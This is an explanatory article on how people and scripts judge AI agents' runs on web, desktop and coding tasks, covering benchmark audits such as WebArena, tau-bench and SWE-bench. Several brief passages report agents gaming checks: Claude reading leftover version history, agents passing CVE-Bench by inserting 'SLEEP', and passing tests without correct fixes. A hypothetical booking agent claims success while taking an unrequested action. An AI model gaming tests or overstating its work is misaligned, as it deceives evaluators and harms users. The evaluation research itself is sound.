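# Human evaluation of AI agents that use tools, browse the web and complete multi-step tasks

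## What raters of agents judge, and how it differs from rating a chat answer

In human evaluation of AI agents, people judge how well an AI system carried out a task. An agent here is an AI model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as clicks, searches or commands, and observing the results. The task may be ordinary, such as buying cereal online, or specialised, such as updating schedules in the software a company's IT department uses. Researchers collect human judgments to learn how often agents succeed and to check the cheaper automatic scoring used for many published success rates.

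An older practice, from chatbot research, is to have raters read chatbots' answers and say which they prefer. The rater can see the whole of each answer. The results of an agent's work are mostly outside the conversation, in an order, a changed file or a calendar entry, so a rater can read everything the agent wrote and still not know whether it did the job.

### The agent loop and the trajectory

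An agent's environment is the set of websites, applications, files and accounts it acts on. Some environments are live sites that the public is also using, and others are sandboxes, which are closed copies that researchers can reset after each attempt. In both, the agent works in a loop. A program describes the current state of the environment to the model, the model writes a reply, and the program extracts the chosen action from the reply and carries it out. The loop repeats with the resulting page or output until the model issues a stop command or reaches a step limit. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to stop.

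Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, wrote this loop down in symbols for agents that use a web browser. At step $i$ the agent receives an observation $o_i$, writes a reason $r_i$ and takes an action $a_i$. The browser engine $B$ then yields the next observation, $o_{i+1} = B(o_i, a_i)$. The trajectory strings these steps together in order and adds one last observation:

$$\mathcal{T} = \big((o_i, r_i, a_i)_{i=1}^{n-1},\; o_n\big)$$

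The inner bracket holds the observation, reason and action of each step, from step 1 to step $n-1$.

A run with $n$ observations has $n-1$ actions and ends with an observation of the page as the agent left it. Each observation contains a screenshot and two text descriptions of the page: the Document Object Model, which is the browser's tree of page elements, and the accessibility tree, which is an outline that software derives from the Document Object Model.

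Raters work from a slightly different sequence from the one the agent saw. In the study by Lù and colleagues, raters saw the goal, the screenshots, and the agent's reasons and actions, but one of the four models behind the agents, Llama 3.3, reads only text and had worked from a text version of each page. Screenshots leave out page structure and hidden attributes that the accessibility tree contains, so raters could also open the trees and the environment itself when the screenshots were not enough to reach a judgment.

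The reasons a model writes during a trajectory need some caution, because they can be wrong about the page it is working on. In one run, a user asked for the product page of the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that this was the right one. Raters can see this mistake at once from the screenshots, but not from the written reasons alone.

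### Message, final state and path

A rater may judge three parts of an agent's run: the final message to the user, the final state of the environment, and the path of actions the agent took. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide for developers, uses a flight booking to distinguish the message from the state. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) applies the same rule to email. The evaluator checks the mail server's log instead of asking the model whether it sent the message.

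An agent's final message can be accurate when the task is unfinished, or wrong when the agent has taken all the necessary steps. In one of the runs that Lù and colleagues describe, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon figure on the box. The agent found the right cereal, put it in the cart and told the user what it had found. Its steps were sensible and its message was accurate, but it stopped before buying the cereal. In another run, the user wanted the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent took all the necessary steps and the driving time was on the screen, but it reported that the task was impossible.

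Whether the agent's message, its path or the final state of the environment matters most therefore depends on the task. When a user asks a question, the message is the product, and the environment need not change. When a user orders a purchase, the final state determines success, and a modest or clumsy message matters little. The path matters in its own right when the user has ruled out certain methods, or when the agent may have touched things it shouldn't have. Lù and colleagues asked raters whether the actions achieved the goal, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects, and whether it looped without making progress. Only the first question determined success. An agent that buys several irrelevant products along with the one the user wanted is marked for side effects, whether or not it is judged to have achieved the goal.

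### A hotel booking

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to book a refundable hotel room in Lisbon with breakfast for two adults, from 12 to 14 March, for at most €300 in total, and to add the stay to the team calendar. The agent uses a booking site and a calendar application, then reports that it completed the whole task.

| What the user asked for | What the run left behind |
|---|---|
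| Hotel room in Lisbon, 12 to 14 March | Room in Lisbon for those dates |
| Two adults, with breakfast | Two adults, with breakfast |
| At most €300 in all | €288 |
| Refundable rate | Non-refundable rate |
| Stay in the team calendar | Entry in the calendar, one day late |
| Nothing else | Newsletter subscription in the user's name |

A rater who read only the message would pass this run. The booking confirmation would reveal the rate, but only to a rater who remembered to look for the word "refundable", since every other line is correct. To find the calendar error, the rater has to open a different application or find the right screenshot. The newsletter is even harder to catch, because nothing in the request would prompt a rater to look for one. It appears in the path, perhaps as a box that the agent ticked or left ticked on the payment page, or in the account settings afterwards.

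### How people rate chat answers

Rating a chat answer is a much smaller job than rating an agent's work. People either score a single answer or pick the better of two answers to the same question. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used comparisons in two settings. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions in eight fields, from creative writing to mathematics. One asks for a travel post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence begins with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask two unnamed models their own question, vote for an answer, and only then learn which models they were. It gathered around 30,000 votes in a month, and its operators use such votes to rank models.

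An MT-Bench rater saw the question, two answers under neutral labels and a short instruction. The instruction told the rater to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. Raters could skip up to five questions when unsure, and they could look at a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions. The researchers paid $20 for 20 questions and put the hourly rate at about $35, which implies a little under two minutes a question.

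The study's best-known result concerns a language model used as a judge in place of a human rater. With ties excluded, GPT-4 and a human rater chose the same winner in 85% of cases, and two human raters did so in 81%. This is the source of the often-repeated figure of over 80% agreement, which somewhat overstates agreement for both pairs. The 85% is based on 859 of 1,343 votes. With ties included, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, compared with the third expected by chance. The votes also record only which answer people preferred, and people may prefer an incorrect answer.

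The finding is now old, but later work on chat answers has broadly agreed with it. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared human votes with those of a newer judge, GPT-4.1. The judge sided with people fairly often when they had a clear favourite. It declared a tie on only 4.25% of the single-turn questions, and in 1,102 cases it picked the answer that people had voted against. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) still treats human preference as an important reference for validating automatic judges. In all of these studies, people based their judgments on the text of the answers and their own knowledge.

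### WebGPT, a step between the two

This arrangement already fits less well when a model browses before it answers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each turn, the model received a summary containing the question, the text of the page at its current position and a few other details. It replied with a single command to run a search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page, go back, quote a passage or stop. The summary was its only record of earlier steps. When browsing ended, the model wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

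That is an agent's loop, and the models the researchers evaluated could take up to 100 actions. But the raters still compared text. They saw two answers to the same question, each with its own references, and said which was better overall or that the two were equally good. The researchers collected about 21,500 such comparisons and used most of them to train a model to predict human preferences. In 56% of cases, raters preferred the best system's answers to those of people who had used the same browser.

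Nakano and colleagues included references so that raters could judge factual accuracy without doing their own research, which the researchers call difficult and subjective. They also compared WebGPT's answers with the most popular answers from the forum Reddit, this time with the references removed, and raters preferred WebGPT's in 69% of cases. The researchers put less weight on this figure than on the 56%, partly because it is hard to check facts in an answer without sources, even with a search engine.

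Raters could therefore see part of how the model reached its answer, but only through passages it had chosen itself. These references left out the pages that the model read but didn't quote, including any that contradicted its answer. A bad run could do little damage, though, because WebGPT had no commands for filling in a form or paying for an order. Once it finished browsing, there was no changed booking or calendar to inspect. When an agent can book a hotel room, raters also have the booking to check.

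### What is different about judging a run

El Filali and Bedar describe the change as a shift from asking whether an output is correct to asking whether the system behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints. The most immediate consequence for raters is that they can no longer find all the evidence in the answer itself. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the difficulty of testing agents to two features that older tests lacked. Testers have to set up a working environment with tools, and the results are free text, code or edited files instead of category labels. In the hotel case, the decisive facts are in a booking record, a calendar and a mailing list. A rater needs access to all three, or a record good enough to replace them.

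The state an agent leaves behind is easiest to inspect in a sandbox, where a researcher can open the database directly. On a live site, the rater may need the user's login, or may have to rely on confirmation emails and screenshots from the run. Raters can also change the state while checking it. If one rater tries to cancel the Lisbon booking to find out whether it is refundable, the next rater may no longer see what the agent left.

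Good chat answers also take many forms, but a rater can recognise one without knowing how it was produced. An agent can take many valid routes and often reach many valid end points, since any room in Lisbon that meets the conditions will do. Anthropic warns against marking an agent down for departing from an expected sequence of steps, because agents regularly find workable approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. This is partly why fixed scripts misjudge runs. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking task in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic thinks it found a better solution for the user. A rater working for the airline might well have disagreed. People therefore have to agree whose interests count before they can call an unexpected route clever or improper.

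Steps in a run also depend on each other far more than sentences in a chat answer do. An answer with one false sentence may be otherwise sound, but a mistake in a trajectory carries forward because each observation follows from the action before it. Suppose the hotel agent chose the non-refundable rate on its ninth action. It could then enter the guests' names and pay without error, and still complete the wrong purchase. A rater counting wrong steps would find only one, even though very little of the later work served the user's purpose. An agent may also make a mistake early, notice it, go back and finish correctly, in which case the path looks poor but the final state is good.

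Two raters a year apart can read the same chat answer, but the websites an agent used may have changed by the time someone rates its run. Hotel prices, for example, change by the hour, so a run that found the cheapest suitable room on Monday may look careless to someone who checks on Thursday. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise test designers to freeze the environment when they release a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and not to rely on outside websites that keep changing. Live sites are still useful for testing because real users send agents there. Lù and colleagues included one set of tasks on the open web, in which the agents visited 66 different domains. They had to replace the search engine at the starting point because the original blocked automated browsers, which would have made the tasks impossible for any agent. For runs on live sites, screenshots taken at the moment of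 action may be the only reliable evidence of what the agent had to choose from.

Many of an agent's actions cannot be undone. A poor chat answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, whereas the hotel agent has already spent €288 that the user may not get back. The rater must therefore consider how serious a mistake is as well as whether there was one. A late calendar entry, which takes seconds to fix, is much less serious than a non-refundable payment. Sandboxes prevent real harm during testing, but researchers must clear away the traces of each run before the next begins. Anthropic found that its model Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by looking through the version history left by earlier attempts. A rater who saw only the later run might have attributed its success to skill.

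Judging an agent's run takes longer than judging a chat answer. Two minutes was enough for an MT-Bench question. At five seconds a screenshot, a rater needs two and a half minutes just to look through a run of 30 steps, before opening the calendar or checking the terms of the booking. Anthropic lists fatigue and uneven coverage among the drawbacks of reading such records by hand. Each verdict also covers only one run, and agents vary from one attempt to the next. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row ($0.75^3 \approx 0.42$), so deciding whether to rely on it requires judging several runs of the same task.

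### What carries over from chat rating

Much of what works for rating chat answers also works for rating agents. Raters still need written criteria and instructions for handling vague requests. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on it. The hotel request mostly meets that standard, though two raters might disagree about a room in a suburb just outside the city limits. Neutral labels are still useful because a rater who knows which company built an agent may expect more or less of it. Raters can also still compare two runs side by side, though they have to read both.

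Raters of agents face the same choice of scale as raters of chat answers. El Filali and Bedar argue that ratings from 1 to 5 are unstable, because one rater's 3 is another's 4, and that pass or fail yields better agreement, but they give no figures. The argument is plausible for a task with a single clear goal, but a pass-or-fail scale would give the hotel run the same fail as a run that never found a hotel.

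Reference solutions may matter more for agents than they did for chat. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The answers misled it even on problems it could solve when asked separately. With a reference solution, the failures fell to 3 of 20. For an agent's task, the equivalent is a written description of the state a successful run should leave behind, including what should stay unchanged.

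Fluent text can also persuade raters. In the MT-Bench study, the researchers showed raters GPT-4's reasoning whenever it disagreed with their vote, and the raters were willing to change their choice in 34% of those cases. Some of these changes may have been improvements, but the study did not establish who was right. When an agent reports success, its closing message is also a fluent case for a favourable verdict. The rater of the Lisbon run therefore has good reason to open the booking and the calendar first and read the agent's account of them last.

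## Why programmed checks misjudge agent runs

Few research groups can pay someone to check the outcome of every run, so many rely on programmed checks. These are fixed scripts that compare what the agent said or did with an answer or condition that the test's designers wrote in advance. A script gives the same result each time it checks the same run, but it covers only the outcomes its author foresaw. People who have reviewed these results have found that some successful runs count as failures (false negatives) and some failed runs count as successes (false positives).

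### What the scripts compare

The simplest check is a string match on the agent's final message. A whole-string match passes only if the message equals the reference answer, while a substring match passes if the answer appears anywhere in it. Other scripts compare the web address where the run ended with the expected one, or read one element of a page, such as the text of a posted comment. A state check compares database records, files or settings with those a successful run should leave behind. For coding tasks, designers usually write unit tests, which run the agent's code and fail if it doesn't behave as expected.

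One benchmark may use several of these. WebArena, a widely used set of tasks on self-hosted copies of shopping, forum, map and other sites, uses whole-string, substring and state matching, and a language model judges some answers. Each kind of script could misjudge a run of the Lisbon hotel task in a different way.

| Check | Condition in the script | A wrong verdict it could give |
|---|---|---|
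| Whole-string match | The message equals "€288" | Rejects "The total is €288" |
| Substring match | The message contains "€288" | Accepts "I couldn't book the room at €288" |
| Web address | The run ends on the confirmation page | Rejects an agent that went on to fill in the calendar |
| Page element | The dates appear in a given box on the page | Rejects a correct booking after the site changes its layout |
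| Database state | City, dates, guests and price are right | Accepts a non-refundable rate, if the script omits that field |

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a score to mean what it appears to mean. The first, task validity, holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the task should measure. The second, outcome validity, holds when the check returns a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. Together they form a chain:

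$$\text{target ability} \iff \text{task success} \iff \text{positive result}$$

Either link can fail in either direction. A capable agent fails if the website blocks automated browsers, and a weak agent passes if the answer is easy to guess. Both are failures of task validity. The wrong verdicts in the hotel table are failures of outcome validity, because the task is sound but the script scores the result wrongly. A person who reviews the run can correct the verdict. An invalid task has to be repaired or removed, because a blocked run doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded on a working site.

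Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks against a checklist built on these conditions. They found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven. For eight of the ten, the developers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation.

### Successes that the checks reject

Lù and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of benchmarks' official checks with human verdicts. They collected 1,302 runs on 351 tasks from five benchmarks, and six experts in web agent research labelled the runs as successful or not.

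The official checks had a precision of 83.8%, which means that about five in six of the runs they accepted were successes according to the experts. Their recall was only 55.9%, so they missed 44% of the runs that the experts judged successful. The two figures together give the effect on a published score:

$$\frac{\text{reported successes}}{\text{true successes}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{0.559}{0.838} \approx 0.67$$

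For every 100 successes that the experts counted, the official checks reported about 67, and some of those 67 were really failures.

One WebArena task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. If an agent replies in a full sentence that the closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park, the script marks the answer wrong because it requires the whole reply to equal "Acadia National Park". Any human rater would pass the reply, since it answers the question correctly and the task didn't ask for a particular format. Zhu and colleagues note that if a task tells the agent to reply with the name alone, a full sentence is a genuine failure to follow instructions.

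An error that affected all agents equally would lower the scores but leave the ranking intact. On WebArena, it didn't.

| Model behind the agent | Success rate according to experts | Success rate according to official checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

GPT-4o scored nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL in the experts' judgments but four points lower under the official checks. Claude's lead over Qwen fell from 22 points to about one under the checks. Exact matching may explain part of the difference, because it would penalize a model that tends to answer in full sentences more than one that replies with a bare name.

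This reversal is based on only 78 tasks per agent, with a gap of seven tasks in the experts' judgments and three in the checks. But the experts' judgments also differed from the checks on two other benchmarks. On VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on images, experts rated GPT-4o 14 points higher, while the two models tied on the checks. On WorkArena++, a set of multi-part tasks in business software, experts again rated GPT-4o higher, while Qwen scored higher on the checks.

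Programmed checks still misjudge runs by newer models. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on 165 tasks selected from WebArena and had people review the runs that the official script marked as failures. The reviewers overturned a verdict only when the evidence showed that the run met the task's requirements, and an agent's own claim to have finished did not count as evidence. They reclassified 9 to 14 runs per configuration as successes, which raised success rates by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Some of these runs gave answers with the right meaning in the wrong format. In others, the agent made the required change but the script missed it, or the agent reached a valid result and then ended the run with an action that the script did not accept.

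The review also changed the apparent effect of allowing the agent more steps. When the researchers raised the limit from 15 steps to 25, the official score fell from 49 successes to 43. After human review, the totals were nearly equal, at 58 and 57. Gan and colleagues did not review recorded successes, so their corrections could only raise a score.

### How often a recorded failure is wrong

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined whether five benchmarks had correctly recorded each of 150 runs as a failure. They drew 93 of the runs from the collection by Lù and colleagues and the other 57 from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of a benchmark in which agents operate desktop software.

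They judged 23 of the verdicts wrong, or 15.3%. In 16 cases (10.7%), the check had rejected a successful run. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken, so no agent could have completed it as supplied. Another five runs left too little evidence to decide.

| Benchmark | What the check compares | Failures reviewed | Rejected successes | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
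| WebArena | Answer, web address, page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Answer, web address, page content, images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | Answer to a question about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
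| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena case, the script failed an agent that had correctly listed which five of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, from another. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

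The audit covers only recorded failures, so it doesn't estimate how often these benchmarks accept a failed run. The labels are also uncertain. Two AI models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The other 46 labels rest only on the models' agreement. Across the 104 runs that all four labelled, the share of benchmark verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% by one of the models to 20.2% by one of the human groups. The 95% confidence interval for the overall share is 10.4% to 22.0%.

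WorkArena's check showed no errors in 24 runs, which is consistent with its design, since it reads structured records and doesn't have to interpret sentences. With so few runs, however, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in eight. On WorkArena++, which has longer tasks on the same software, the experts working with Lù and colleagues judged the GPT-4o agent successful in 18.4% of tasks, while the official checks passed it in only 4.6%.

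A 15% error rate is compatible with checks that miss 44% of successes, because the two figures have different denominators. The percentages that Lù and colleagues published imply that the experts counted 119 successes in 310 WebArena runs, and that the official checks missed 55 of them, or 46%. But the checks rejected 229 runs in all, most of which had really failed, so the 55 make up only 24% of the recorded failures. That is close to the 21.7% that Dong and colleagues found in their small WebArena sample. As agents improve and fewer runs truly fail, a check with the same recall will be wrong about a larger share of the failures it records.

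### Failures that the checks accept

The best-known false positives come from τ-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. Some customers ask for things the company's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, so the check passes any run that does not change it. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns an empty response also passes. These tasks make up only 6% of the retail set but 38% of the airline set. The empty-response agent therefore scores 38% on the airline set, ahead of the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

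A human rater would fail the silent agent because the customer received no answer. The script passes it because the final state is correct and no condition covers the conversation. In a few other τ-bench tasks, the reference answer is text copied from the database, and the script checks whether the agent's output contains it. An agent that prints the entire database passes those too, so a useless agent can pass 40% of the airline tasks. An agent can pass in these ways without intending to cheat, though agents also exploit checks deliberately.

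WebArena has similar faults on a smaller scale. Its substring checks ignore everything else in a reply, so an agent can pass by listing the right answer among irrelevant ones. When the correct answer is "N/A", the model that judges replies accepts an empty one. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

### One benchmark, two kinds of error

WebArena's official checks accept some failed runs and reject some successful ones. Of the 310 runs that experts labelled, the checks accepted 81, and a precision of 79.0% means that 17 of those were failures. The checks also missed 55 successes. They reported a success rate of 26%, compared with 38% according to the experts. Without the 17 false positives, the reported rate would have been 21%. Because the two kinds of error partly cancel, the overall score can look more accurate than the individual verdicts are.

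Both errors occur because designers choose a check separately for each task. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report by the developers of an agent of that name, counts 176 WebArena tasks whose string match only requires the reply to include certain text and 45 that require an exact match. The developers also corrected 71 tasks with faulty labels, from spelling mistakes to contradictions that changed the verdict. They had an interest in the outcome because their own agent's score depended on it.

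Loosening a strict check doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. If the Maine task used a substring match, the sentence about Acadia would pass, but so would a list of every national park in the United States or a reply stating that the closest park is not Acadia National Park. A human rater can easily tell these answers apart by reading them, whereas a programmer writing a check has to anticipate each wording.

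Errors in both directions also occur when agents call tools directly instead of clicking through websites. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts examine 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). Some scripts required one sequence of calls when other sequences would have worked. Other scripts counted an unchanged database as success, as τ-bench does. Two of the four benchmarks use model judges, so the 18.5% is not an error rate for programmed checks alone.

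### Drift and easy routes

A valid task can become invalid when the website it uses changes. Mind2Web contains tasks that people wrote for real websites, each with recorded steps that completed it. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, sampled 650 of these tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference steps, because sites had changed their structure or removed a feature the task needed.

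Many of the checks for OSWorld's Chrome browser tasks locate a page element by its label in the site's code. When a site changes those labels, the check has nothing to compare. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, and they estimate that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. Because 13 is 28% of 46, the estimate implies that the agent could do all the broken tasks.

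Live websites can also make a task too easy. Claims in 2025 that agents succeeded almost 90% of the time came from WebVoyager, a benchmark on 15 popular sites. Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without using the site in any other way. It completed 51% of 100 sampled tasks by their own manual evaluation.

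A user who wanted only the answer might be satisfied with that, and a check that passed the run would be correct. The problem is task validity, because WebVoyager is supposed to measure how well an agent operates websites, and about half of the sampled tasks didn't require it to. Xue and colleagues then assembled Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 sites. The crude agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample, including nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones. When they tested six established agents on the full set, with people judging the runs, the best reached 61%. The fall from 90% reflects harder tasks as well as stricter judging, so it doesn't show how large the error in the earlier scores was.

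### Unit tests and the SWE-bench audits

Unit tests can also misjudge an agent's work, even though they run it instead of matching strings. In SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, the agent has to fix the code behind real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The tests come from the fix the project's developers adopted, and the agent cannot see them. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

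OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the problem description never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gave the function a different name failed.
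- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered work that nobody had requested. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had corrected three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that were difficult for its model, and these are more likely to be faulty. Even if all the other problems are sound, the faulty ones it reported would still make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%. OpenAI also has some interest in blaming the test for its model's failures, but the two examples are specific enough for an outsider to check.

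SWE-bench Verified also has errors that favour agents. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed the tests for 5.2% of its problems without producing a correct fix. OpenAI's auditors also found that every frontier model they tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem description, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that was missing from the description, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from the software's release notes. A narrow test may therefore favour models that have seen the answer and reject capable models that haven't.

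OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Any broken tasks that the filter missed would add to both counts. A commenter in the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* informally claims to have audited the full set and found a lower share, 15% to 24%, to be unsolvable.

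Many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro were again overly strict tests. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers considered the main fault to be insufficient testing, which could let an incomplete fix pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks, because only 70% are sound. Those passes could come from lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory, and the score alone doesn't show which.

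### What repair achieves

Researchers need not abandon programmed checks. Most of the faults are specific and fixable, and in the comparison by Lù and colleagues, the official checks still had higher overall precision than any of the model judges. Several teams have responded by repairing existing benchmarks. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), WebArena-Verified keeps the original benchmark's setting but has audited tasks and reference answers, new deterministic scripts and numbered versions of its data. Its scripts check recorded interactions as well as final answers.

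CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into vulnerable web applications, provides the clearest evidence that repairing faulty checks works. One of its checks looked for the command `SLEEP` in the database log as a sign of a successful attack. The command could appear in the log without having run, so agents could pass by adding it anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this had inflated performance by 32.5%. A separate fault let agents reach a server directly when they were supposed to make the application contact it, and fixing this lowered success rates by 10%.

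Results for checks built carefully from the start are also encouraging, with some reservations. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that presents websites in the styles of different periods, has scripts to check 229 of its 231 goals. On a set of collected runs, the scripts' verdicts matched those of a GPT-5.1 judge 99.87% of the time, but both methods are automatic and can make the same mistake. Vaghasiya and colleagues compared the checks in their own new benchmark with expert judgments and report 95.5% agreement, against 81.5% for the benchmarks they audited. However, the tasks are different, and the team was assessing its own benchmark.

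Repaired benchmarks still contain errors. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 17.5% of the failures recorded on the repaired version of OSWorld were wrong. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified had gone through three expert reviews, but OpenAI later found at least 82 faulty problems. Reviewers can easily miss a narrow test when they read it beside the solution it was written for, because that solution passes.

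Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, traces many such faults to this habit of working backwards from one answer. Drawing on experience with Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, he recommends running a task repeatedly and reading the failed attempts, since agents often find correct approaches that the task's author hadn't considered. To test whether a check is fair, he suggests temporarily adding the intended method and some hints to the instructions. If an agent can then pass, the check is fair to anyone who uses that method, and if it still fails, the fault may be in the check. Passing doesn't show that the check accepts other valid methods, so someone still has to read the runs that used them.

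Repaired benchmarks also need maintenance. *Web$hell* (2026) used WebArena-Verified to test a system that gives agents access to the web, but had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they depend on could no longer be downloaded.

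## Checking what the agent changed in outside systems

A rater can check state by hand instead of with a script. The rater looks in the systems that hold the actual records and compares their state before and after the run. If the changes don't match the user's request, the rater then works out how that happened.

### Comparing records before and after a run

To make the comparison, someone has to save a record of the starting state before the agent begins. For the Lisbon task, the record should include the user's reservations on the booking site, the team calendar for March and the user's account settings. Without this record, an agent that did nothing could appear to have booked a room if an earlier run had left a Lisbon booking in the account.

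The rater then lists the changes that success requires, preferably before seeing what the agent did, because a nearly correct result makes it easy to forget a condition the agent missed. The Lisbon task requires a new reservation that meets all the user's conditions and a new calendar entry for 12 to 14 March. Nothing else should change.

After the run, the rater opens the reservation in the user's account on the booking site and the entry in the team calendar, because the agent's closing message and the confirmation page may be incomplete or out of date.

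| Record | Before the run | Required afterwards | Found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation: city and dates | None | Lisbon, 12 to 14 March | Lisbon, 12 to 14 March |
| Reservation: guests and meals | None | Two adults, breakfast | Two adults, breakfast |
| Reservation: total price | None | At most €300 | €288 |
| Reservation: cancellation terms | None | Refundable | Non-refundable |
| Team calendar entry | None | 12 to 14 March | 13 to 15 March |
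| Newsletter setting | Off | Off | On |

If $R$ is the set of changes that the task requires and $D$ is the set that the rater finds, the comparison produces two lists:

$$\text{missing} = R \setminus D \qquad\qquad \text{unrequested} = D \setminus R$$

The newsletter is on the unrequested list. The calendar mistake is on both lists, because the calendar lacks the entry it should have and contains one it shouldn't. A sensible rater treats these as one faulty entry, so that the mistake isn't counted twice.

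The rater then goes back through the trajectory to find the step that caused each difference. The cancellation terms differ because the agent chose the non-refundable rate in its ninth action. The calendar error has at least two possible explanations. The agent may have typed 13 March, or it may have typed 12 March correctly and the application may have shifted the entry while converting between time zones. Both would leave the same wrong date in the user's calendar, but a developer would need to fix different things, and the rater can tell which error occurred only from the trajectory.

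### How benchmarks compare states

Each task in τ-bench comes with a specification of the state the company's database should be in at the end. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes the same rule in τ-bench's successor, tau2-bench, which covers an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A run scores 1 if the final state matches the specification and 0 if it doesn't. This works well when the request determines the outcome, as when a customer wants to move one booking to a particular flight. It suits the Lisbon task less well because many different rooms would satisfy the user.

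Desktop software has no single database to compare, so OSWorld uses code written for each task, as Dong and colleagues explain. A "getter" retrieves a file, setting or other piece of application state from the virtual machine, and a metric compares it with what the task requires. WorkArena checks records by reading fields in the business software ServiceNow, much as a rater would open the Lisbon reservation and read its cancellation terms.

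*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, combines an automatic comparison with human judgment. It has 258 tasks in simulated mobile apps, with 511 tools available to the agent. A simulated user sends images during the conversation, such as a photo of an event poster, and the agent has to act on them. Each task comes with a list of entities (individual records, such as a contact or a calendar event) that the agent should create, update or delete.

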